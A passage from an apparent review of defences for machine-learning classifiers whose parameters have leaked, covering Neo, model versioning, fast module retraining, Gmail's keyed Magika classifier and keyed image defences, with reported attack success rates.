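| Abdelnabi and Fritz, with varied architectures and optimisers | 0.2–1.8 |
| Trapdoors | 0.9–1.6 |

The trapdoors probably failed because an attack computed on several versions exploits weaknesses they share and avoids the trapdoors specific to each. Neo has the same problem to a lesser degree, so its filter weakens as more versions leak.

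The comparison is unfair to TRS and to Abdelnabi and Fritz's method, because Neo had a filter and they did not. Without the filter, Neo would not have recovered from even one leak by this measure. Models trained with TRS might have done much better with a filter, but they would still have been less accurate on ordinary inputs, by about ten percentage points on ImageNet.

### Attackers who know about the filter

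Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Neo worked and had its face generator. Some of these attackers tried to make attacks that fit the leaked versions less closely, for example by randomly resizing the picture at each step or by stopping before the leaked model was certain. These attacks were harder to detect but transferred less well, and they reduced the number of breaches Neo could recover from by at most about one.

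In one test, the attacker used queries to find the filter's threshold and then looked for inputs that would barely pass it. Fewer than 36% of these inputs fooled the replacement, and 37% of those also got past the filter, so at most about 13% of attempts succeeded. This hardly affects Neo's score because it is below the 20% limit, but ordinary attacks after one leak succeeded less than 1% of the time.

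Other attackers altered their copies of the leaked versions. They deleted some of the weights and retrained the rest, or tried to make the model forget its hidden faces before training it on new ones. The second attack had the largest effect, reducing the number of breaches Neo could recover from by up to 1.7, from 7.1 to 5.4 on CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues think someone could probably design stronger attacks.

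The Neo evaluation did not include one possible attack that needs no extra data. An attacker with seven leaked versions could compute attack inputs on six of them and use the seventh as a stand-in for the replacement. The attacker could then run the filter offline and send only the inputs that fool the seventh version without setting off the filter. Neo would compare the new version with all seven, but the extra comparison would catch few of these inputs because they are not fitted to the seventh. Katzir and Elovici found that the success of transfer attacks can depend heavily on the starting picture, so selecting inputs this way could help the attacker considerably.

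### An attacker with more data

The results above depend on the attacker having none of the hidden examples and only 10% of the training data. The limit on training data matters most, because it prevents the attacker from training good new versions from scratch. Shan and colleagues let attackers train substitutes on the leaked versions' answers, but after one leak the filter caught more than 94.9% of attacks built on them, because the substitutes had copied the leaked model's particular weaknesses.

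Instead of copying the leaked model, an attacker with all the training data could generate new sets of faces, train ten versions by Neo's own method and compute an input that fools all ten. If the attacker leaves the leaked model out of this calculation, the input is as likely to have a lower loss on the replacement as on the leaked model. The filter flags only inputs with a lower loss on the leaked model, so after one leak it would catch at most about half of the attacks that fool the replacement.

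If these attacks transferred as well as the ones Shan and colleagues tested, more than 40% would succeed. That is twice the limit for a recovery, so by this estimate Neo would not recover from even one leak. The filter would do better with more leaked versions to compare, but the attacker could also train more.

Whether an attacker can get the data depends on the task. An attacker may be unable to get a hospital's private images, but the skin-cancer images that Shan and colleagues used in their tests are public. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and the code-hosting site GitHub for their attacks on Gmail's file classifier. They did not study Neo, but their work shows that an outsider can sometimes gather enough similar data to train many substitutes.

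Shan and colleagues also rely on other defences to stop attackers who work mainly through queries, so an owner who uses Neo would have to run one of those defences as well. They argue that query-based attacks are weaker than those computed on a leaked model and that existing defences already give reasonable protection.

### Running and storing the old versions

The filter has to run every input through all the leaked versions as well as the new one, so computation grows with each leak. On one graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 5 milliseconds before any leak and 35 after seven. For ImageNet, the time rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds. The owner can shorten the wait by running the versions in parallel on several processors, but the total computation stays the same.

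A more serious problem is that the filter keeps the old versions on the server that runs the current model. Someone who breaks in for the first time after seven leaks gets all eight versions and can immediately compute a joint attack, even if the earlier break-ins were by other people who never shared what they took.

Shan and colleagues considered a filter that does not need the old versions. It would search near each input for the point with the lowest loss and use the result to estimate how closely the input fits a leaked model. They rejected it because it takes too much computation for practical use and relies on assumptions about the lowest loss that may not always hold.

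### Later tests

No independent group appears to have published a test of Neo. The main later test comes from Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Neo. They report that attacks on versions trained with random hidden data still transfer at rates of around 90%, and that the filter loses effectiveness as more versions leak.

Ding and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are also hard to reconcile with Neo's score of 7.1 breaches under PGD attacks. They combined Neo's filter with hidden data chosen to reduce transfer, and 22.5% of attacks still succeeded after seven leaks. Random hidden data with the same filter did considerably worse, which suggests that Neo had passed the 20% limit by then. They counted only attacks that had already fooled at least one leaked version, which raises the success rate, but this probably explains little of the difference because about 97% of the attacks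 in the original tests fooled the leaked versions. Neo's score may therefore depend considerably on the details of the attack and the training.

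## Choosing the hidden data: model versioning and its results

Random hidden data leaves most attacks working, so Ding and colleagues tried to lower the transfer rate. Their method trains many candidate replacements and deploys the one that best resists attacks built on everything leaked so far. On CIFAR-10, 7% of attacks worked after one leak, but 75% worked after seven. These results are for an attacker who uses only the leaked versions. An attacker who trained new versions by the same method could probably do much better after the first leak, though nobody appears to have published a test of this.

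### How the algorithm works

In the SVM analysis, one well-placed hidden point could move the whole boundary. To do something similar in a deep network, the owner picks a point in the network's feature space and makes pictures whose features match it. The owner first trains an ordinary model on the original data to provide the feature space, then follows four steps.

1. **Find feature points.** Compute the average features of each class. Multiply the features of individual pictures by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5, and keep the results that lie more than a set distance from their class average.
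2. **Make hidden pictures.** Generate 2,000 pictures with a GAN and alter each one, in up to 100 steps, until its features nearly match a chosen point. Label them all as the class to be protected, meaning the class that attackers want the model to output.
3. **Train candidates.** Train a new model from scratch on the original data plus hidden pictures equal to 20% of the protected class's training examples. Repeat with other feature points to build a pool of 50 models.
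4. **Choose the next version.** After a leak, compute attacks jointly on all the leaked versions, try them on every remaining candidate, and deploy the candidate that they fool least often.

To illustrate step 1, suppose a model has two features and a class average of (4, 0). A picture with features (4, 2) is 2 units from the average. Multiplying its features by 1.5 gives (6, 3), which is 3.6 units away and could serve as a hidden point. But a picture at (2, 0) would move to (3, 0), because multiplication moves points away from zero, which can bring them closer to the average. The distance check removes such points. The factor stays below 1.5 because there may be no picture whose features lie much further out.

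Step 2 alters pictures much as DVERGE does, by reducing the distance between a picture's features and a target. Unlike DVERGE, it does not limit how much a picture may change, since the picture does not have to look like anything in particular. All the hidden pictures for a class share one target point because several points might pull the boundary in different directions and partly cancel each other out.

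The owner has to train and test candidates because there is no known way to predict which points will work. Ding and colleagues measured the distances between hidden points in three ways, and none of the measures correlated meaningfully with ordinary accuracy or transfer. Because the search is greedy, the owner does not need to know how many leaks to expect and can add candidates to the pool at any time.

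### Protection after one leak

Ding and colleagues tested the method on three of the tasks used for Neo: CIFAR-10, skin cancer and faces. For each task they trained 50 candidates and chose a sequence of eight versions. Their main tests used targeted PGD attacks, with 1,000 altered inputs against each version. They counted only inputs that had already fooled at least one leaked version.

Hidden data hardly affected ordinary accuracy. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.9% to 98.6% on faces, and rose from 88.7% to 90.5% on skin cancer. The extra pictures may have helped on skin cancer because the original training set was small.

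Attacks computed on one version and tried on another in the same sequence succeeded 19% of the time on average for CIFAR-10, 13% for skin cancer and 2% for faces. The rates did not rise steadily along the sequence, so an attacker had no obvious best version to build attacks on.

Most of this improvement seems to come from how the owner makes the hidden pictures rather than from choosing among the candidates. Ding and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 candidate as the leaked model and measured how often attacks transferred to the other 49. The rate was below 20% for 25 of them and below 40% for all 49, compared with around 90% between versions with random hidden data. They had picked a leaked model with low average transfer, so the rates could have been higher if a different model had leaked. In the sequence of eight, where they also chose the replacement, the rate after one leak was 7%.

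At a 7% success rate, an attacker would need about 14 different pictures on average to get one past the replacement. That may be enough protection for a service that investigates failed attempts, but probably not for an upload filter that lets people keep trying.

### Protection after repeated leaks

The compound attack became much more successful as more versions leaked. The table shows the success rates on CIFAR-10, with and without Neo's filter. The cautious attacker sends an input only if it has fooled every leaked version.

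| Versions leaked | No filter | No filter, cautious attacker | With filter | With filter, cautious attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 35% | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 61% | 66% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 77% | 25% | 27% |
| 7 | 75% | 84% | 22% | 28% |

The chosen hidden data allows recovery from one leak without the filter and from about four with it, by the 20% limit that Shan and colleagues used to define a recovery. Ding and colleagues describe the rise in transfer as graceful and consistent with their theory. However, the 75% is about twice the bound of 0.37 that their two-dimensional example gives for a sequence of eight. The theory may correctly predict that transfer rises, but it predicts the size of the rise poorly.

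Although transfer between pairs of versions was low, a single input computed jointly on seven versions succeeded 75% of the time. Seven independent attempts, each with a 19% chance of success, would succeed at least once 77% of the time. Each leak therefore helped the attacker about as much as another independent attempt would have, without the risk of sending more inputs.

After seven leaks, the attacker's caution cuts the share of attacks that fail from 25% to 16%, and it requires only some offline computation. More than 90% of the attack inputs had already fooled every leaked version. Given the success rates in the table, the remaining inputs must almost never have fooled the new version, so an attacker loses little by discarding them.

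These results also depend on protecting only one class. When Ding and colleagues protected three classes instead of one, the attack's success rate after seven leaks rose from 75% to 86% without the filter and from 22.5% to 27% with it. Protecting one class might be enough for a content filter, where attackers want the label "acceptable". A face recognition system would need to protect every person whom an attacker might impersonate, but the tests covered at most three classes.

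Ding and colleagues used PGD attacks both to choose the versions and to test them. Luck in the selection probably matters little, because if they compared 49 equally good candidates on about 1,000 attacks, the winner would look only three or four percentage points better than it was. The more serious concern is that a candidate chosen for resisting PGD may not resist other attacks. Ding and colleagues also tried Carlini–Wagner and EAD, but these transferred less well than PGD. A method designed to transfer, such as OPS, would be a harder test. Ding and colleagues call for tests with stronger compound attacks.

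### Comparison with other replacements

On CIFAR-10, models trained with the chosen hidden data resisted compound attacks better than models made with a new initialisation, a new batch order, random hidden data or TRS, the method that penalises aligned gradients. They also did best when Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison with VGG-16, another architecture.

The results for random hidden data are the most informative because they separate the effect of choosing the data from the effect of adding any at all. The table shows how often compound attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 after seven leaks.

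| Hidden data | One class protected | Three classes protected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Chosen | 75.2% | 85.8% |
| Random, with filter | 56.1% | 49.1% |
| Chosen, with filter | 22.5% | 27.0% |

With one protected class, the filter removed 70% of the successful attacks on versions with chosen hidden data, but only 44% of those on versions with random hidden data. Making versions more different therefore stopped some attacks and made others easier to detect.

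The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Neo, which normally adds hidden data to every class. The filter did better with random hidden data in three classes than in one. If that trend continued, Neo with hidden data in every class would do better than the table suggests, as it did in Shan and colleagues' own tests.

TRS trains a fixed number of models together, so the owner has to decide in advance how many versions to make and cannot easily add more. Ding and colleagues could train eight TRS models only on CIFAR-10, because each pass through the training data took more than 16 hours on the other two tasks. They also cite a transfer rate of 79% for a group of five DVERGE models, compared with the 3–6% described earlier for groups of three. This suggests that DVERGE may not scale well, although the two figures may come from attacks of different strengths.

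### What the pool costs

An owner who uses this method trains 50 models but deploys only a few. Based on timings that Ding and colleagues measured on one graphics processor, making the hidden pictures and training all 50 models takes about 11 hours for CIFAR-10, 34 hours for faces and 58 hours for skin cancer. Choosing each new version then takes less than 15 minutes.

The owner can do most of this before any leak and then replace a leaked model almost immediately, though the stored pool of models also needs protection. An owner who starts training only after discovering a leak must either leave the leaked model running or take the service offline until the replacement is ready.

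Ding and colleagues did not test the method on ImageNet because the pool would take too much computation, especially with many classes to protect. Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions on ImageNet to test Neo, so training a pool is possible, but making the hidden pictures would also be a large job. Adding 20% to every class would take about 256,000 altered pictures per version, or 13 million for a pool of 50. At the speed measured on skin images, one processor would need about two months. A large company could manage that, but it would not know in advance whether the method works with 1,000 classes. Attacks generally transfer less on ImageNet, which might help, but protection fell when the number of protected classes rose from one to three, which suggests that covering a thousand would be much harder.

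### An attacker who trains a pool

An attacker does not need to predict or reconstruct the next version, which Ding and colleagues argue a large choice of replacements prevents. As with Neo, an attacker with similar data could train a pool of models by the owner's method, using other feature points, and compute inputs that fool as many of them as possible.

The results for repeated leaks suggest roughly how well this might work. Seven leaked versions let an attacker fool the eighth 75% of the time. Seven versions that the attacker trains with the same data and method should be about as useful as seven leaked ones. They could be more useful, because the owner chooses each replacement to resist attacks on the leaked versions but cannot test it against models that only the attacker has. The attack might then succeed about 75% of the time after the first leak, instead of 7%, and perhaps as often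 without any leak.

More models would probably help the attacker further. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks transfer better when the attacker computes them on more substitute models. It reported success rates above 90% even against proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, OpenAI had not trained GPT-4o to differ from the substitutes, so the rate could be lower against a version trained with chosen hidden data.

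The estimate could be wrong for other reasons. The attacker's ordinary model would have somewhat different features from the owner's, so the hidden pictures might push the boundaries in other directions. An attacker with little data would train poor substitutes. The closest test so far is Shan and colleagues' test of Neo, in which the attackers had too little data to train new versions from scratch.

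Ding and colleagues could have tested this attack without training more models, by giving the attacker 25 of the 50 candidates and choosing the replacement from the other 25. This would show how much a pool helps the attacker. An owner could run the same test before relying on the method. The attacker would need about as much computing time as the owner, so building a full pool on CIFAR-10 would take about 11 hours on one processor.

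### Replacing only a small part of the network

*Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure* (Shin, Yun and Bae, 2026) aims for speed instead. The method keeps the leaked network and adds a small module right after the first layer. After each further leak, the owner resets the module to new random values and retrains it. The rest of the network keeps its leaked weights, apart from some running averages, so the attacker already has nearly all of the replacement.

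The module is based on Hopfield networks, which settle into a stable state by lowering a quantity called energy. It treats the features from the first layer as the starting point of a flow:

dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx) − εx + F(x₀)

Here x is the features, x₀ is their starting values, W is a set of learned weights, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, F is a small learned layer, and ε is a constant set to 0.12. The first two terms draw nearby starting points together as the flow continues, which dampens small changes to the picture. The third term carries information about the original picture, so it can let part of an attack through. Shin and colleagues limit the size of W because training was unstable without a limit.

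The module is described as pulling altered features back towards those of ordinary pictures. Its equation makes the features settle, but only training can ensure they reach the right values, so the owner trains the module on attacks computed on the leaked model.

Shin and colleagues compared this with adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network at a low learning rate. They tested both against attacks computed on the leaked model. The table shows accuracy over 50 passes through the data, with the best result for fine-tuning. The last column averages four attacks designed to transfer.

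| Task and network | Method | Unaltered pictures | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Fine-tuning | 77% | 75% |
| | New module | 90% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | Fine-tuning | 82% | 80% |
| | New module | 93% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, InceptionV3 | Fine-tuning | 58% | 54% |
| | New module | 74% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Fine-tuning | 60% | 56% |
| | New module | 72% | 46% |

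The module's main advantage is its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Attacks reduced accuracy by 8 to 26 percentage points with the module, but by only 2 to 4 points with the fine-tuned networks. The module was still more accurate under attack in two of the four cases because its accuracy was higher to begin with. Fine-tuning was also disadvantaged by training on attacks computed on the network being trained instead of the leaked one. The fine-tuned VGG-16 was only 14% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures after the first pass, which suggests that the training settings were poor.

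The method's speed is more convincing. After training on 5% of CIFAR-10, WideResNet with the module classified about 73% of pictures correctly under transfer attacks, nearly matching fine-tuning's best result after 30 passes. With InceptionV3, the module was about three points behind fine-tuning's best. A full pass took around 700 seconds with InceptionV3, so 5% of the data would take about 35 seconds, compared with hours for a pool of 50 models.

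Shin and colleagues also tested attackers who had kept up to 30 leaked versions and averaged their gradients. When the owner trained each new module on attacks of the same kind, accuracy stayed stable through all 30 leaks. When the owner trained instead on attacks computed from the versions' averaged weights, accuracy dropped sharply after 10 to 12 leaks. They present the 30 leaks as an improvement on Neo's 8 to 10, but Neo's figure depends on its 20% limit for targeted attacks, so the two numbers measure different things.

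Fast retraining helps the attacker too. Someone with the leaked network could insert a new module, train it on a small amount of similar data and repeat this 30 times in under 20 minutes. This would be easier than training a pool of whole models because the attacker already has the rest of the network. The owner could train against attacks on the leaked modules but not against attacks on modules the attacker made. Shin and colleagues did not test this attack.

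## A deployed test: Gmail's file classifier and secret keys

The experiments on images rarely included an attacker who trains many models. Nasr and colleagues tested such an attacker against the classifier that helps Gmail choose a malware scanner for each attachment. Lightly encrypting the input under a secret key worked best of the defences they tried, and Gmail adopted it. The key gives no protection if it leaks along with the model, or if the attacker can experiment on the live service. Attacks on similar defences for images suggest that the Gmail test left out some stronger attacks.

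### How Gmail used the classifier

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too much computation. Gmail first looks for the signatures of known malware. It then uses several checks, including a file-type classifier called Magika, to send each file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. *Magika* (2024) estimated that the classifier sent several million files a day to Microsoft Office scanners that would otherwise have missed them. If Magika gets the type wrong, a malicious file may never reach the scanner that would have recognised it.

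Magika is a small convolutional network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the start, middle and end). At the time of the study, it sorted files into 113 types. Google published the parameters in early 2024 and Gmail used the same ones, so anyone could compute a white-box attack, as they could after a leak.

Nasr and colleagues tested ten files of each type. Changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and changing ten fooled it on nearly every file. When the altered file also had to keep working, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success on seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent an altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. That file also had to get past Gmail's other checks. The success rates below count only the classifier's mistakes, so they overstate how often malware would get through.

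### New seeds and architectures

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences against an attacker who did not have the new model's parameters but still had the published model and could train many substitutes.

Retraining from a new seed helped against an attacker with one substitute model. With ten changed bytes, the attack worked 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the white-box attack. That is a larger reduction than a new seed gave against strong attacks on images, perhaps because changing only ten bytes of a file leaves it close to the boundary between two types.

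The protection weakened as the attacker trained more substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even one extra substitute noticeably helped the attacker, and with enough of them the success rate approached the white-box level. Such a search tends to remove changes that exploit the quirks of one model, much as averaging over seeds removes the random part of a linear model. An attacker with little computing power could instead change more bytes or send several versions of the file.

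Changing the architecture reduced transfer further when the attacker had only the published model. To imitate this defence, the researchers trained substitute models with randomly chosen architectures, varying the number of layers and the number of neighbouring bytes each layer combined, and kept those that were at least 95% accurate. Attacks built on a varied group of these models transferred better than attacks built on a single model, but still did not always work. Accurate alternatives were easy to find because recognising file types is a fairly easy task. On a harder task, fewer architectures might work well, which would limit both the attacker and the owner.

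### Secret offsets

The owner can also change which bytes the model reads. Nasr and colleagues moved the three slices by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths, keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. The attacker knew this method but not the chosen positions and lengths.

This considerably reduced the transfer of attacks built on a single substitute. But an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with random settings raised the success rate above 90%. An attacker who could also send test files to the service and see the results needed fewer substitutes, because the results helped narrow down the offsets.

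The number of possible settings made little difference. If each slice could start in any of 400 places, there would be 64 million combinations, before counting different lengths. The attacker succeeded after trying a tiny fraction of these because similar settings give similar models. For example, two 512-byte slices that start 100 bytes apart share 412 bytes.

### Adversarial training

Nasr and colleagues also trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes changed to fool the published model. Each private model resisted attacks of the size it was trained on, but nearly all larger attacks succeeded.

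Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training used ten-byte attacks, and below 90% with 15-byte attacks. According to *Magika*'s project page, Google uses the classifier on hundreds of billions of files a week across Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Even the smaller drop would mean 2 billion more mistakes for every 100 billion files. An attacker could also train substitutes in the same way, so the researchers did not take this defence further.

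### Similarity unpairing

Some companies run a large model on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones. An attacker can take the phone version apart and use it to attack the server model. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) studies this setup and proposes similarity unpairing, which trains the public phone model and the private server model to have unlike gradients.

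Their goal was modest. They accepted that the server's model would have weaknesses and only wanted to avoid making it easier to attack by publishing the other one. A company could achieve this by training the public model separately, with other data and another architecture, because an attacker could have done the same without its help. But this would mean maintaining two training systems, and the small model would probably be less accurate. Hong and colleagues instead started from the private model and briefly trained a copy to minimise

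L(f′(x), y) + λ cos(g, g′)

Here f′ is the copy, L is its ordinary loss, and g and g′ are the two models' gradients for the input x. The factor λ sets how strongly training pushes the gradients apart.

They measured transfer as the ratio of the private model's accuracy loss under attacks computed on the copy to its accuracy loss under white-box attacks. A ratio of 1 means the copy is as useful to an attacker as the private model. These are the results for PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

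| λ | Accuracy of the copy | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.86 |

The method worked very well at one setting and hardly at all at the others, so an owner would have to tune λ carefully. The penalty also favours gradients that point in opposite directions, which could help an attacker who reverses the attack. TRS avoids this by penalising the absolute value of the cosine.

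Hong and colleagues also trained a copy for 200 more passes through the data without the penalty, and the ratio stayed at about 1. An owner who only continues training a leaked model would therefore get almost no protection against PGD.

Nasr and colleagues tried unpairing on Magika. It had little effect on accuracy and reduced the transfer of attacks from the published model. But the attacker could use the same method to make new models unlike the published one, and attacks that fooled several of them also worked better on the private model. With more of these models, the attacker could reach 90% success by changing far fewer bytes.

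After an unplanned leak, the owner would have to use the method in reverse, because it can now change only the replacement. Any loss of accuracy would then be in the replacement. Neither study tested the reversed method, and attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other.

### Encrypting the input

Nasr and colleagues concluded that they needed a transformation with too many settings to imitate, each presenting the data to the model quite differently. They based it on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses a secret key to scramble data in 16-byte blocks. AES normally runs for 10 to 14 rounds. A standard round replaces each byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with part of the key.

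The Gmail defence uses a single round of encryption. The owner picks a key, encrypts the 1,536 bytes from each training file, and trains the model on the encrypted bytes. The service then encrypts the corresponding bytes of every incoming file before passing them to the model.

More rounds would hide the patterns the model relies on. Many PDFs, for example, begin with the eight characters "%PDF-1.5", which fill half of the first block. In a standard round, each output byte depends on four input bytes. Two of those come from these characters and two from the rest of the block, so traces of the opening survive. After two rounds, each output byte depends on all 16 input bytes, so PDFs that continue differently after the opening have little in common in that block. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly as they added rounds.

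They also encrypted each block separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption. Cryptographers avoid this for secret messages because it reveals patterns, but the model depends on those patterns. Chaining the blocks, so that each one affects the next, reduced accuracy considerably. A single round of encryption is much too weak to protect a message, but that matters less here because the attacker never sees the encrypted bytes, only what Gmail does with the file.

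To test the defence, the researchers gave the attacker 512 substitute models, each with its own key and seed, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, about 20% of attacks worked on the private model. Without the defence, 90% worked with only 13 changed bytes. Some of the successes against the defence may not have been due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also sometimes makes the classifier fail.

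A new key works better than a new seed because it changes the data the model learns from. A byte value that makes one model more likely to label a file a spreadsheet may have no such effect on a model trained on files encrypted with a different key.

The encryption takes less than a microsecond per file. Google says Magika takes about 5 milliseconds to classify a file on one processor, so the added delay is negligible.

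Nasr and colleagues conclude that having the published model gives an attacker no advantage. That is plausible, but they did not compare attackers with and without it. They also used fewer substitutes than against the secret offsets, 512 instead of 4,096. The attack might improve with more, but it would need to improve a lot to succeed.

Google has continued to publish Magika while Gmail uses a private version. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced a model that recognises more than 200 file types and reported over a million downloads a month. The key therefore gives owners a way to share a model without exposing the one in use.

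### After the key leaks

Someone who steals both the parameters and the key can compute a white-box attack despite the encryption. The owner then has to choose a new key and train a new model. This needs no new data or design, but it takes far longer than re-randomizing the memory addresses that protect ordinary software. Google says Magika's training set grew to more than 3 terabytes for version 1.0.

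The test with 512 substitutes suggests that a new key would restore most of the protection. A stolen model with an old key gives the attacker much the same information as a substitute trained with another key, so the test resembles an attack by someone who has collected 512 earlier versions. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, versions with chosen hidden data failed against 75% of compound attacks after seven leaks. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but a key seems much easier to renew than hidden data.

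Keeping the key secret does not help against an attacker who tests files on the live service. Gmail applies the key to every file it receives, so an attacker can alter a file, see whether it gets through, and try again without knowing the key. Nasr and colleagues found that searching directly on the private model worked better than transferring attacks to it. The owner needs other ways to stop this kind of search, such as limiting attempts or blocking accounts that keep sending malware.

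The size of the change also limits an attacker less here than it does with images, because a malicious file only has to work and doesn't have to look right to a person. An attacker may be able to change far more than 50 bytes, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes does not fully measure an attacker's effort.

### Sitatapatra

A key can also go inside the network. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) considers a manufacturer that sells the same camera software to households and banks. An attacker could buy a cheap home camera, study its classifier, and use the results to attack a bank. To prevent this, *Sitatapatra* gives each version of the classifier its own key.

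The key sets limits on the network's internal values. One key in the tests was the rule 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, where x is an internal value. If x cannot be negative, the rule allows values up to about 0.28. Training penalises larger values, so ordinary pictures rarely produce them. An attack computed on a network with another key may produce them, which triggers a detector. The key also sets random factors that strengthen or weaken parts of the network, to make the gradients of different versions less alike.

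Shumailov and colleagues computed attacks on a network with one key and tried them on a network with a different key. The table shows results for single-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Limit on the change | Altered pictures classified correctly | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 59% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 24% | 93% |

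The detector caught large changes but missed moderate ones. At 0.05, the network misclassified more than half of the pictures and the detector flagged almost none. Shumailov and colleagues report detecting more than 95% of all attacks on this network, but their detailed results show that rate only for Carlini–Wagner attacks.

Most of the protection against Carlini–Wagner came from the detector. With different keys, the second network classified 21% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 15% when the networks had no keys and differed only in their initialisation. The keys therefore seem to have added little.

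Similar keys also gave similar networks. Changing the rule to 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 lowers the limit on internal values only from 0.28 to 0.22, and attacks transferred almost perfectly in one direction between networks with these two keys. So, as with the secret offsets in the Gmail test, far fewer keys are useful than are possible. Shumailov and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains many networks with other keys.

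The system can also help trace an attack to the version the attacker used to compute it. Shumailov and colleagues generated attacks on networks with four different keys and trained a classifier to recognise which network each attack came from. For single-step attacks, the classifier was right 90% of the time when it predicted either of the two most distinctive keys, but only 53–56% of the time when it predicted either of the two similar ones. When they mixed several types of attack, it identified the source correctly 40% of the time overall, compared with about 25% for guessing.

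Even imperfect tracing could be useful, since an owner has to know which version leaked before replacing it. Combined evidence from many attacks might reveal the version even if each identification is unreliable. But every key requires a separate training run. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a separate key for each bank and several dozen for mass-market cameras, but not one for every camera sold.

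### Published attacks on keyed defences

Image researchers had tried keyed inputs before the Gmail study. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) divided each picture into small blocks and used one key to alter the colour values in every block. The method either shuffled the values, inverted half of them, or encrypted half of them with a cipher that replaces each value separately. The last column shows how often PGD attacks computed on a substitute model with a different key fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier.

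| Change to each 4 × 4 block | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | not tested |
| Shuffle the values | 92% | 72% | 5% |
| Invert half of them | 93% | 73% | 1% |
| Encrypt half of them | 92% | 72% | 6% |

These rates are low and the loss of accuracy is small, but the attacker had only one substitute model. In the Gmail test, some defences that worked against attacks built on one substitute failed when the attacker used many.

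AprilPyone and Kiya also considered an attacker who had the keyed model's parameters but not the key. They expected the key to protect the model even then. But with the inversion method, the attacker could work out enough of the key to succeed 78% of the time, by checking how accurate the stolen model was with different guesses. The other two methods appeared to resist the attack, which succeeded about 3–4% of the time.

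Rusu, Calian and colleagues then broke the shuffling method without finding the key (*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, 2022). They trained a small network to stand in for the secret shuffling, so that the stolen classifier worked properly on ordinary pictures. Attacks computed through this combination reduced the real system's accuracy to 0%.

This attack requires the keyed model's parameters, so it does not defeat a replacement whose parameters are still secret. But if the parameters leak, an owner should not count on the key, even if the key is still secret. Storing the key on a separate server, for example, might not protect the model. Nasr and colleagues did not test whether Gmail's encryption would still work as a defence after such a leak.

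Rusu and colleagues also proposed a stronger keyed defence, called LINAC. For each picture, it trains a tiny network to predict each pixel's colour from its position, starting from random values set by a 64-bit key. The classifier then takes the tiny network's internal values as input instead of the picture. With the correct key, the classifier was 93% accurate on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy averaged about 30% when the researchers tried 100,000 wrong keys, so the key affected what the classifier had learned.

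They tested LINAC with attacks computed on several kinds of source model. The attacks changed each picture by at most 8/255. A picture counted as correctly classified only if the classifier withstood every attack in that row.

| Source of the attacks | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ten LINAC models with other keys | 76% |
| One ordinary model | 82% |
| One adversarially trained model | 39% |
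| All 23 source models tested | 37% |

An adversarially trained model with no key was much more useful to the attacker than ten keyed models that used the same defence. This may be because attacks on adversarially trained models change features that many models rely on, as Awad and colleagues found on ImageNet. Alternatively, the keyed models may have had complicated decision boundaries that made good attacks harder to compute.

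All 512 substitutes in the Gmail test used the same kind of encryption as the private model. Nasr and colleagues state that attacks computed on entirely unrelated models might still transfer, and the LINAC results suggest that such models could be a better source of attacks than keyed ones. The 20% success rate may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

### Other kinds of data

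Nasr and colleagues suspect their defence works because file types differ so much that the model can still tell them apart after some scrambling. They doubt it would work as well on harder tasks, where the patterns are subtler.

The results from shuffling images support that doubt. AprilPyone and Kiya found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% with blocks two pixels wide to 76% with blocks 16 pixels wide. An earlier method that shuffled the whole picture was 65% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 10% accurate on ImageNet. Image classifiers rely on how neighbouring pixels are arranged, and strong shuffling destroys that information.

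Milder changes preserve accuracy even on ImageNet. Encrypting half of the colour values in each block lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, because it leaves every value in its place and does not mix it with others. But a change that preserves so much of the picture may also preserve weaknesses that models with different keys share. The tests on one substitute cannot rule this out, and even LINAC was tested with only ten substitutes that had other keys.

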